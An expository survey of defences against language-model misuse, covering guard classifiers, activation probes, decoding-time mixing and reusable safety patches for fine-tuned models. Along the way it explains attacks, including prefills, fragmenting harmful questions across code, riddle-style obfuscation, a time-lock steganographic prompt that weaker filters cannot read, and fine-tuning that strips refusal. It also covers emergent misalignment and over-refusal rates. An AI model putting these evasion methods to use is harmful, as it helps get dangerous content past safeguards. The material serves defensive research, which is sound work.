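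Zheng and colleagues train their guard, RSafe, to reason about whatever categories its instructions contain. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and use about 10,000 public examples. For each example, the guard writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a label. Training gives a reward for a correct label and a smaller one for the right format, then compares each chain's reward with the average for that example. If three of four chains are correct and only correctness counts, the average is 0.75, so training strengthens each correct chain by 0.25 and weakens the wrong one by 0.75.

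They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On WildGuardTest, which the team did not use in training, RSafe scored 77.2%, the same as an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model. RSafe did better on jailbreaks (66.8% against 60.9%) and slightly worse on plain prompts (84.5% against 87.2%). When Zheng and colleagues added the test's own categories to the instructions, RSafe's overall score rose to 82.3%, though the other guards were not given them. Despite its reasoning, RSafe scored lower than two older guards on a set of model responses to XSTest prompts, with 81.6% against 93% for both.

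### False alarms and where to set the threshold

A classifier scores the text, and the service blocks it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, which are then refused. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or 8.7%, are correct.

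Benchmark results tend not to show this problem because benchmarks contain a much higher share of harmful text than real traffic does. The same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 97% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but an F1 score of 16% on the traffic in the example.

An operator can reduce false alarms by sending flagged requests to a second check. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, it confirms about 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so 90% of the final flags are correct. However, two classifiers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

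To set thresholds for their input and output classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false alarms they would accept. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, they allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. They then tried combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits. Refusals rose more than average for questions about chemistry.

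### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody found one that answered all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for public use.

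The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreaks that differed in kind from the training examples, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%.

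These filters reduced successful attacks far more than harmlessness training did. On a sample of prompts from the earlier contest, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without harmlessness training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. All these rates are low partly because many attackers had reworded their questions until little harmful content remained.

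*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers later found in this design. Attackers could split a harmful question into fragments, for example across functions in a piece of code, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in riddles or with innocent names for chemicals, which an output classifier could not interpret without the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

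Cunningham and colleagues therefore use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. They first run a check that needs less computation, and send the classifier only the exchanges that look suspicious. In the latest version, this first check is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the external classifier, so combining their scores works better than combining the scores of two external classifiers.

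Training the probe posed a problem because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which gives *z̄_t* at token *t*, and weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

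If two positions have scores of −2 and 2 and τ = 1, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.98. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating the harmless beginning as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

The table compares the successive systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

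| System | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, original = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

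The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 of them, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The protected model also changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last system. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the third system, although only with automated tools and much effort. Comparing the latest refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported would exaggerate the improvement, since Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the original design.

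Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the system could be more robust if the classifiers' signals influenced which tokens the model chooses, or if the model were trained to resist obfuscation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

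### Passing a warning to the protected model

Safety Context Injection, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses risk reports to give filters a good option besides blocking or allowing a prompt when its risk is uncertain. The lightweight version uses an open model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, as a guard to label prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. Only prompts labelled unsafe are blocked. A slower version replaces the guard with an agent, a language model that can look for known jailbreak patterns, extract names and run toxicity classifiers before it writes its report.

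The table gives the attack success rate against Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, on harmful requests from AdvBench. The last two columns show the agent version, each with a different model as the agent.

| Attack | No defence | Guard model | DeepSeek-V3.2 agent | GPT-OSS-20B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citations (DarkCite) | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguise and reconstruction (DRA) | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
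| Story, one turn | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Story, several turns | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Hijacked reasoning (AutoRAN) | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agents usually stopped more attacks than the guard, but no version stopped more than half of the multi-turn attacks. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer shows no sign of refusal, even if it is harmless. Without any defence, the answers to DarkCite had an average harmfulness of 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the large drop in DarkCite's success rate prevented little harm. Against AutoRAN, the guard reduced average harmfulness from 2.77 to 1.30, even though most attacks still got an answer.

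### What a weaker filter cannot catch

A filter is usually smaller than the model it protects, because running a second large model on every request would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in size can make some harmful prompts impossible for the filter to detect. Their argument uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

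One such puzzle starts with a random number *r* and asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in all. With *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, and 2¹² also gives 4. With large primes and a large *t*, the shortcut remains fast while the repeated squaring takes a long time.

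The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, and the attacker hides them in the wording of an innocent prompt. For example, if an ordinary writer would begin with "Please" or "Kindly" equally often, the attacker chooses "Please" for a 0 and "Kindly" for a 1, and encodes the remaining bits in later word choices. The protected model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that cannot run long enough to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

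The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also concerns a model built to decode such messages, so it shows that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible model, but not that filters must fail on the models in use today. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a similar result holds for any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. Ball and colleagues also extend the argument to some filters that rewrite prompts.

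Their theorem about output filters applies when the harm in an answer is too hard to compute, even if the filter is no weaker than the model. The harm might be too hard to compute for a business plan whose consequences appear only after someone carries it out. If a capable reader can recognise the harm in the text, the theorem does not rule out an effective output filter.

The results also do not rule out prompt filters as powerful as the protected model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to align the filter too, and might as well use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to classify text, and developers can train it for that task alone. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested in their contest was a fine-tuned copy of the model it protected. The theorems also do not cover checks that read the model's activations. The model has to decode a hidden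 request before it can answer, so its activations may reveal the request even when the prompt does not, though the theorems do not guarantee that a probe would find it.

### Mixing in a safer model's choices

A defender with access to the protected model's token probabilities can combine them with those of a safer model while the answer is being written. Earlier versions of this method required both models to have the same vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, remove that requirement by matching tokens through their text. At each step, the method takes the safer model's 50 most probable tokens and looks up each one's text in the protected model's vocabulary. If the safer model gives a token the probability *p*_safe and the protected model gives the matching token *p*_prot, the mixed score is

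$$f = \alpha\,p_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{prot}}.$$

The default method drops tokens that have no single match and rescales the remaining scores so they add up to 1. Suppose the safer model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.1, while the protected model gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.5 for "I" and 0.4 for "Sure", so the answer is more likely to begin as a refusal.

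ALIGNBEAM normally mixes only the first six tokens, because refusal depends largely on how an answer begins. It starts three candidate answers, has the protected model finish them without further mixing, and returns the one that a small judge model rates safest. DeepSeek-Math, a mathematics model, sometimes began to refuse and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so it needed 20 mixed tokens.

Chawla and colleagues used an aligned Qwen model with three billion parameters as the safer model for five others. Two were base models, and fine-tuning for medicine, finance or mathematics had made the other three much less likely to refuse. The average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. Replacing the safer model with its unaligned base version lowered refusal by about 25 percentage points in the one model tested, so the safer model's alignment contributed roughly half of the gain.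 A version that uses less compute, with one candidate answer, reduced accuracy on mathematics and medical questions by only 0.4 points.

The method worked much worse on jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the average refusal rate rose by 1.5 points, to 21.0%, and the finance model's rate fell by 9.5 points. Over-refusal also increased, from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest for the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Generation took about twice as long with one candidate answer and five times as long with three.

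A simpler method may provide much of the benefit. On the same Llama model, Chawla and colleagues compared ALIGNBEAM with making the model begin its answer with fixed text. The fixed opening produced more refusals on AdvBench (97.7% against 94.4%) and only slightly more over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench (23.7% against 22.3%). A Llama Guard filter refused 99.4% of the AdvBench requests, but over-refusal rose to about 34.5%.

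### Using activations to adjust token scores

*AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) detects harmful requests from the protected model's internal activations. It trains a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token before the answer, keeps the 16 most accurate probes, and averages their probabilities into a risk score *q*. If *q* is below 0.4, AISA does not change the answer. Between 0.4 and 0.85, it shifts the token scores towards a standard refusal, more strongly as *q* rises. Above 0.85, it forces the refusal.

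The probes remained accurate on models that had lost much of their ability to refuse. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had deliberately made unsafe, AISA reduced the average harmfulness score for answers to AdvBench requests from 2.07 to 1.03, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). In an uncensored Mistral-7B model, the average fell from 3.47 to 1.01. These models could apparently still recognise harmful requests, even though they often answered them.

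As with an external filter, thresholds that reduce harmful answers also make the model refuse more harmless prompts. When Song and colleagues lowered the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 in the aligned Llama model, the model refused 47 harmless XSTest prompts instead of 14, while its answers became only slightly less harmful.

### Any-Depth Alignment

AISA checks the prompt before the answer begins, but an answer can turn harmful later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack called a prefill, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Models learn to refuse mainly at the start of their turn and tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. On AdvBench, a harmful prefill of 25 tokens reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models.

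The defence uses the assistant header, a short group of formatting tokens that marks the start of the model's turn. During alignment training, refusals usually come straight after this header, so inserting it again partway through an answer can bring back the tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues do this in two ways.

In the reconsideration variant, the system pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and continues the original answer. This variant needs no training or access to activations.

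The probe variant inserts the header in the same way but doesn't generate any text. It reads the activation *h* at one of the header tokens and computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where *w* and *b* come from training a simple classifier on harmful and harmless answers. The system stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that header tokens gave much better results than the last token of the answer itself, with over 99.5% accuracy on validation data in every model family. The difference between harmful and harmless answers also became clearer as the answers grew longer.

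They then tested Gemma-2-9B with harmful prefills of 500 tokens. "Deeper alignment" in the table means extra training on refusals that begin partway through an answer, and "self-examination" means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. The last two columns show how often each defence refused or flagged harmless prompts.

| Defence | AdvBench refused | HEx-PHI refused | XSTest | MMLU |
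|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Deeper alignment | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Self-examination | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Reconsideration | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The probe detected nearly every harmful answer, but its lead over the best external filter was small. Granite Guardian, an open guard model from IBM, came within half a point of it on AdvBench. The probe may also have had an advantage in this test, because a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful answers wrote both its harmful training examples and the test prefills. The probe's harmless examples came from other sources, so it could have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm.

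Jailbreaks are a more independent test because the protected model writes the harmful answers itself. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe reduced the average success rate of four automated attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. Deeper alignment training did not help against one of these attacks, AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time with that training and 92% without it.

The over-refusal figures for external filters and both variants of Any-Depth Alignment count only the prompts that the check flagged, so they can understate how often the whole system refuses. Gemma already refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts by itself, and adding a probe cannot undo those refusals. False alarms can also add up over repeated checks. If each check had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 40 checks would wrongly stop about 4% of harmless answers.

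The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the answer is, because it reuses computation the model has already done. An external guard with eight billion parameters took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer. In both variants, some harmful text can reach the user before the next check. Like steering, the probe needs access to the model's activations.

Reconsideration depends on the model's own alignment. It restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with 500-token prefills, but did worse on less well-aligned models, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe stayed near 100% on that model too, because it only needs activations that distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones and doesn't need the model to write a refusal. It also still caught about 90% of harmful prefills after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers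 to remove its safety training.

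## Can one safety patch repair many fine-tuned versions of a model?

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, and this can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, the model complied with 42.9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

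A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service may host thousands of checkpoints descended from one aligned model, the parent. Realigning each checkpoint would be expensive, so the provider would prefer a single safety patch, a stored difference in weights or activations that restores refusal in any of them. Repairing them all with one patch is the strictest practical test of a reused intervention, because the provider cannot know what data customers will bring or how long training will last. However, the test varies only the later fine-tuning. All the checkpoints inherit the parent's alignment, so a patch that repairs them may still fail on a model aligned by another method.

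The amount of damage also varies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) scored seven public fine-tunes from the Llama-3.2-1B family for safety, and their scores ranged from 14.2 points below the Instruct model's to 6.2 points above it.

### Adding a patch to changed weights

The simplest repair adds the patch *P* to the customer's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{deploy}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \lambda P, \qquad P = \theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

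Here λ sets the strength of the patch, and θ_unsafe is a copy of the parent that the provider fine-tuned on harmful answers. The patch is the "harm vector" of Hazra and colleagues with its sign reversed.

Suppose a model has two weights. The parent's are (2, 1) and the unsafe copy's are (1, 1), so *P*, the difference between them, is (1, 0). Customer A's fine-tuning produces (1, 4), lowering the first weight, which refusal depends on, and raising the second, which holds the customer's new skill. Adding *P* gives (2, 4), which restores refusal and keeps the skill. Customer B's fine-tuning produces (1, 2), but B's task needs both changes. Adding *P* gives (2, 2), which reverses the first. Customer C trains on harmful answers and ends up with (−1, 1). Restoring C's first weight to 2 takes λ = 3, but the same λ would raise A's first weight to 4, twice the parent's.

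*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this conflict for RESTA, a 2024 method that uses such a patch, by applying it at increasing strength to two fine-tuned models. The share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4% for the model trained on harmful answers, while the summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3% for the model trained on summaries of dialogues.

Changing fewer weights can reduce the interference. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined two conflicting patches, one to strengthen refusal and one to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They kept a random share *p* of each patch's entries, set the rest to zero, and divided the kept entries by *p*, which leaves the expected change the same. They also prioritised entries that mattered to only one patch. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average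 success rate of four jailbreaks on new requests fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 8.0% to 3.3%. They computed both patches on the model they were protecting, so they did not test whether the patches would work on another model.

### Reusing directions from the parent

Zhu and colleagues' SafetyLock was an early attempt to reuse activation directions. It trains a linear probe on each attention head of the parent model to distinguish safe from unsafe answers, and keeps the most accurate heads (24 in Llama-3-8B). For each head kept, it computes the mean difference *d* between activations on safe and unsafe answers. It then adds ασ*d* to the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model, where σ is the spread of activations along *d* and α sets the strength. The added vector is constant, so the provider can store it in the model's bias terms in less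 than 0.01 seconds per checkpoint.

Zhu and colleagues weakened the safety of three models by fine-tuning them on three kinds of data: openly harmful conversations, ten examples that gave the model a new identity, and the Alpaca instructions. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench without and with SafetyLock.

| Parent | Harmful conversations | New identity | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
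| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% → 0.2% | 38.5% → 5.2% | 42.9% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% → 3.3% | 9.4% → 1.7% | 20.8% → 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 80.8% → 16.9% | 82.5% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 1.8% |

SafetyLock also helped when the researchers added jailbreaks to the fine-tuning attack. In a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 84% to 4% and PAIR's from 70% to 14%. The model still answered 98.1% of a sample of Alpaca instructions, down from 99.4%.

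Han and Takahashi used harder tests to look for side effects after applying SafetyLock, RESTA and their own method, Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), to Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints. SDA takes a refusal direction *v* from the parent at each layer and replaces each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W* + λ*vv*ᵀ*W*, which amplifies the matrix's existing output along *v*. SDA applies the same edit to every checkpoint. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight checkpoints, including the unaligned base model. Higher is better in every column.

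| Patch | Safety on harmful requests | Acceptance of harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

SafetyLock nearly halved the acceptance of harmless requests, a drop that had not shown up in the Alpaca test. The comparison is inconclusive because Han and Takahashi tested SafetyLock at only one strength and were proposing a rival method, and because the models were so small that even the parent model scored only 16.9 for knowledge and reasoning. All three judge models gave the same label in just 22.4% of cases.

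SDA also lowered the overall scores of three of the eight checkpoints by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the averages don't show. For one of these, Han and Takahashi recomputed the direction with Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, and a loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. A provider that reuses a patch therefore still has to test each checkpoint, although testing may take less work than repairing each one separately.

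### When the parent's direction works better

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found that a direction computed on the parent model worked better in a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat than one computed on the medical model itself. They edited the same layer at the same strength with each direction. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 31% to 25% with the medical model's own direction and to 4% with the parent's. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the edit with the parent's direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while the edit with the model's own direction responded almost equally to both.

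Their full method, SPECTRA, reuses only the direction. Its edit is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W,$$

where *r* is the parent's refusal direction and Π keeps the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. Chhabra and colleagues computed Π on each fine-tuned model and tuned the strength and the size of Π separately. In a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 1%, and the success rate of harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. In a finance version of Llama-2, the same measures fell only from 62% to 47% and from 8.5% to 7.1%. Refusals of Alpaca instructions rose by at most 1.3 points in the five models tested.

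These results fit the earlier finding that a direction from a supervised Llama model also caused refusals in Meta's Instruct version. But the similarity between refusal directions is a poor predictor of whether a patch will help. Han and Takahashi found that the cosine between each checkpoint's refusal direction and its parent's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 within the Llama-3.2-1B family. A checkpoint with a low cosine gained 6.5 points overall from SDA, while a Qwen checkpoint with a cosine near 1 gained 0.1.

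### Training a patch in advance

TRACE trains its patch to work on models that fine-tuning has damaged to different degrees. Starting from the parent's weights and an empty patch φ, it alternates between two updates:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1};\, \text{harmful answers, tasks}),$$

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1};\, \text{refusals, tasks}).$$

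The first update imitates a customer's fine-tuning, with the patch switched off. The second freezes the damaged model, switches the patch on, and trains the patch to restore refusal while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. As the steps repeat, the model drifts further from the parent, so the patch is trained to work on increasingly altered versions.

The patch is a LoRA adapter, a compact way to store weight changes. Li, He and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for Qwen3.5-9B, using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples. They froze each patch and added it at full strength to every checkpoint fine-tuned from the same model.

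The comparison includes the method from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which briefly retrains each damaged checkpoint on a single safety example. This method works about equally well whichever aligned model wrote the example, but the retraining has to be repeated for every customer. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to StrongREJECT requests after fine-tuning on three harmful datasets, none of which supplied the harmful examples for TRACE's training.

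| Parent | Harmful examples | No defence | RESTA | One-shot retraining | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100 | 18 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama | 500 | 10 | 15 | 67 | 100 |
| Llama | 1,000 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen | 100 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 100 |
| Qwen | 500 | 5 | 3 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

When customers mixed harmful examples with examples of summarising, database queries or mathematics, at least 94% of the patched models' answers were safe. Accuracy on the customers' tasks changed by at most 1.7 points, whether or not the data contained harmful examples. After 30 passes over the harmful data instead of 5, at least 98.7% of the patched models' answers were safe. The patch reduced the parent model's MMLU accuracy from 68.3% to 68.0%.

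Further experiments showed that the simulated fine-tuning was essential. A patch trained only on the undamaged parent gave 16% safe answers, and one trained only on the final damaged model gave 9%. Leaving ordinary tasks out of either update produced a patch that made the model repeat the same tokens and cut its MMLU accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Training the full patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a checkpoint took 0.41 seconds.

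The safety rates come from guard models, so they may include safe answers that are not refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that a refusal classifier and Llama Guard gave different results for 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, mostly because of such answers. Li, He and colleagues also used a GPT model to count refusals. By that count, the patched models refused 94% to 100% of requests, but an unpatched model trained on the 500 harmful examples also refused 58%. The guard models had rated at most 10% of answers from such unpatched models safe. The patched models' safety rates therefore look reliable, but the patch may have improved safety less than the table suggests.

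They did not test over-refusal on prompts such as those in XSTest and left ambiguous requests to future work. This gap matters because the patch learned to give the same refusal to every harmful training prompt.

### Why the checkpoints need a common parent

Reusing a patch is realistic mainly among models with a common ancestor. If a network has two hidden neurons and we swap them along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function, but a patch meant for the first neuron now changes the second. Models from separate training runs can differ in this way, whereas fine-tuning starts from the parent's arrangement and usually changes it only slightly.

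SafetyLock also assumes that its chosen heads still represent safety in the same directions after fine-tuning. To support this, Zhu and colleagues showed that the difference between safe and unsafe answers looked similar in the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, but they illustrated it with only one head. TRACE allows for more change because it trains on a drifting model, but only for the kinds of drift it simulates.

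SafetyLock, SPECTRA and SDA also need a parent that has learned to refuse, because they copy its refusal signal. TRACE might depend less on the parent's ability to refuse because it trains refusal into the patch, but both of the parent models it used were aligned.

### Restoring refusal in reasoning models

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that SafetyLock and similar methods work poorly when there is no aligned parent. Its main examples are the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers asked whether these models had lost the ability to refuse or had stopped using it.

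Prompts alone brought back some refusals. Showing the eight-billion-parameter Llama version examples of refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 33% to 17% on JailbreakBench and from 29% to 1% on AdvBench, but mathematics accuracy fell from 88% to 77%. The researchers then looked for weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input, took the top 40% for reasoning, and excluded those in the top 30% for safety. Removing the weights left in this reasoning set made the models much safer, while removing a random 20% of weights did not. They conclude that reasoning training masks the safety mechanism without removing it.

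A model that has lost part of its reasoning might also be less able to write a detailed harmful answer. The SafeReAct repair is stronger evidence because it preserves reasoning. It trains small LoRA adapters so that the full model's activations match the pruned model's on harmful prompts. A second loss keeps the activations close to their original values on reasoning problems. The training takes 300 steps and needs no example refusals.

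| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |

The method also reduced harmful answers from a medical Llama model from 66% to 6%, while the model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. The results on the two safety benchmarks may be somewhat optimistic, because Li, Si and colleagues used JailbreakBench to choose the pruning settings and AdvBench to identify the weights important for safety. They found refusal rates of only 3% to 4% on harmless XSTest prompts, but they counted refusals by phrase matching. Yang and colleagues found that phrase matching missed most refusals by the eight-billion-parameter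 version of Llama.

SafeReAct must be refitted to each model, with separate pruning and adapters. It does not need an aligned parent, so it is unclear what reasoning training could have masked in the distilled models. It may have masked the representation of harmful requests that base models already have. Any-Depth Alignment's probe still caught most harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning, which is further evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing.

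### Deleting a learned disposition

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that refusal would not fix. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated and often harmless questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf gave the original model the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small "persona" subspace. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being taught.

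Three weight edits made after training failed to remove the model's general disposition towards misalignment. The first aimed to preserve the model's ability to portray a bad character, but reduced that ability at least as much as it reduced misalignment. In the second, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight change produced by fine-tuning. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The third edit removed the persona directions from matrices that write to the residual stream. Injecting the persona afterwards still restored the behaviour at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly measured persona subspace lay in the space the edit had cleared.

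All three edits may have targeted the wrong weights. Each translated the activation subspace directly into weight directions, which overlapped with the directions of misalignment about as much as expected by chance. The fine-tuning update was concentrated in other weight directions, which Nadaf did not edit after training. The experiments also covered only one model, and Nadaf judged the edits by the probabilities of prepared answers rather than by newly generated ones.

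Still, deleting a disposition is harder than restoring refusal. A patch can restore refusal through one sufficiently strong route, even if the harmful knowledge and habits stay in the weights, whereas deleting a disposition requires disabling every route that can produce it. Removing the persona subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, possibly because other routes remained.

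A refusal patch responds to harmful requests, but emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless ones. A model that gives dangerous answers to ordinary medical questions needs to give better answers, and refusing would not fix it. Nadaf did not try a patch trained to improve such answers, so the three failures do not show that repair after fine-tuning is impossible.

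## Does the same intervention work on models aligned by different methods?

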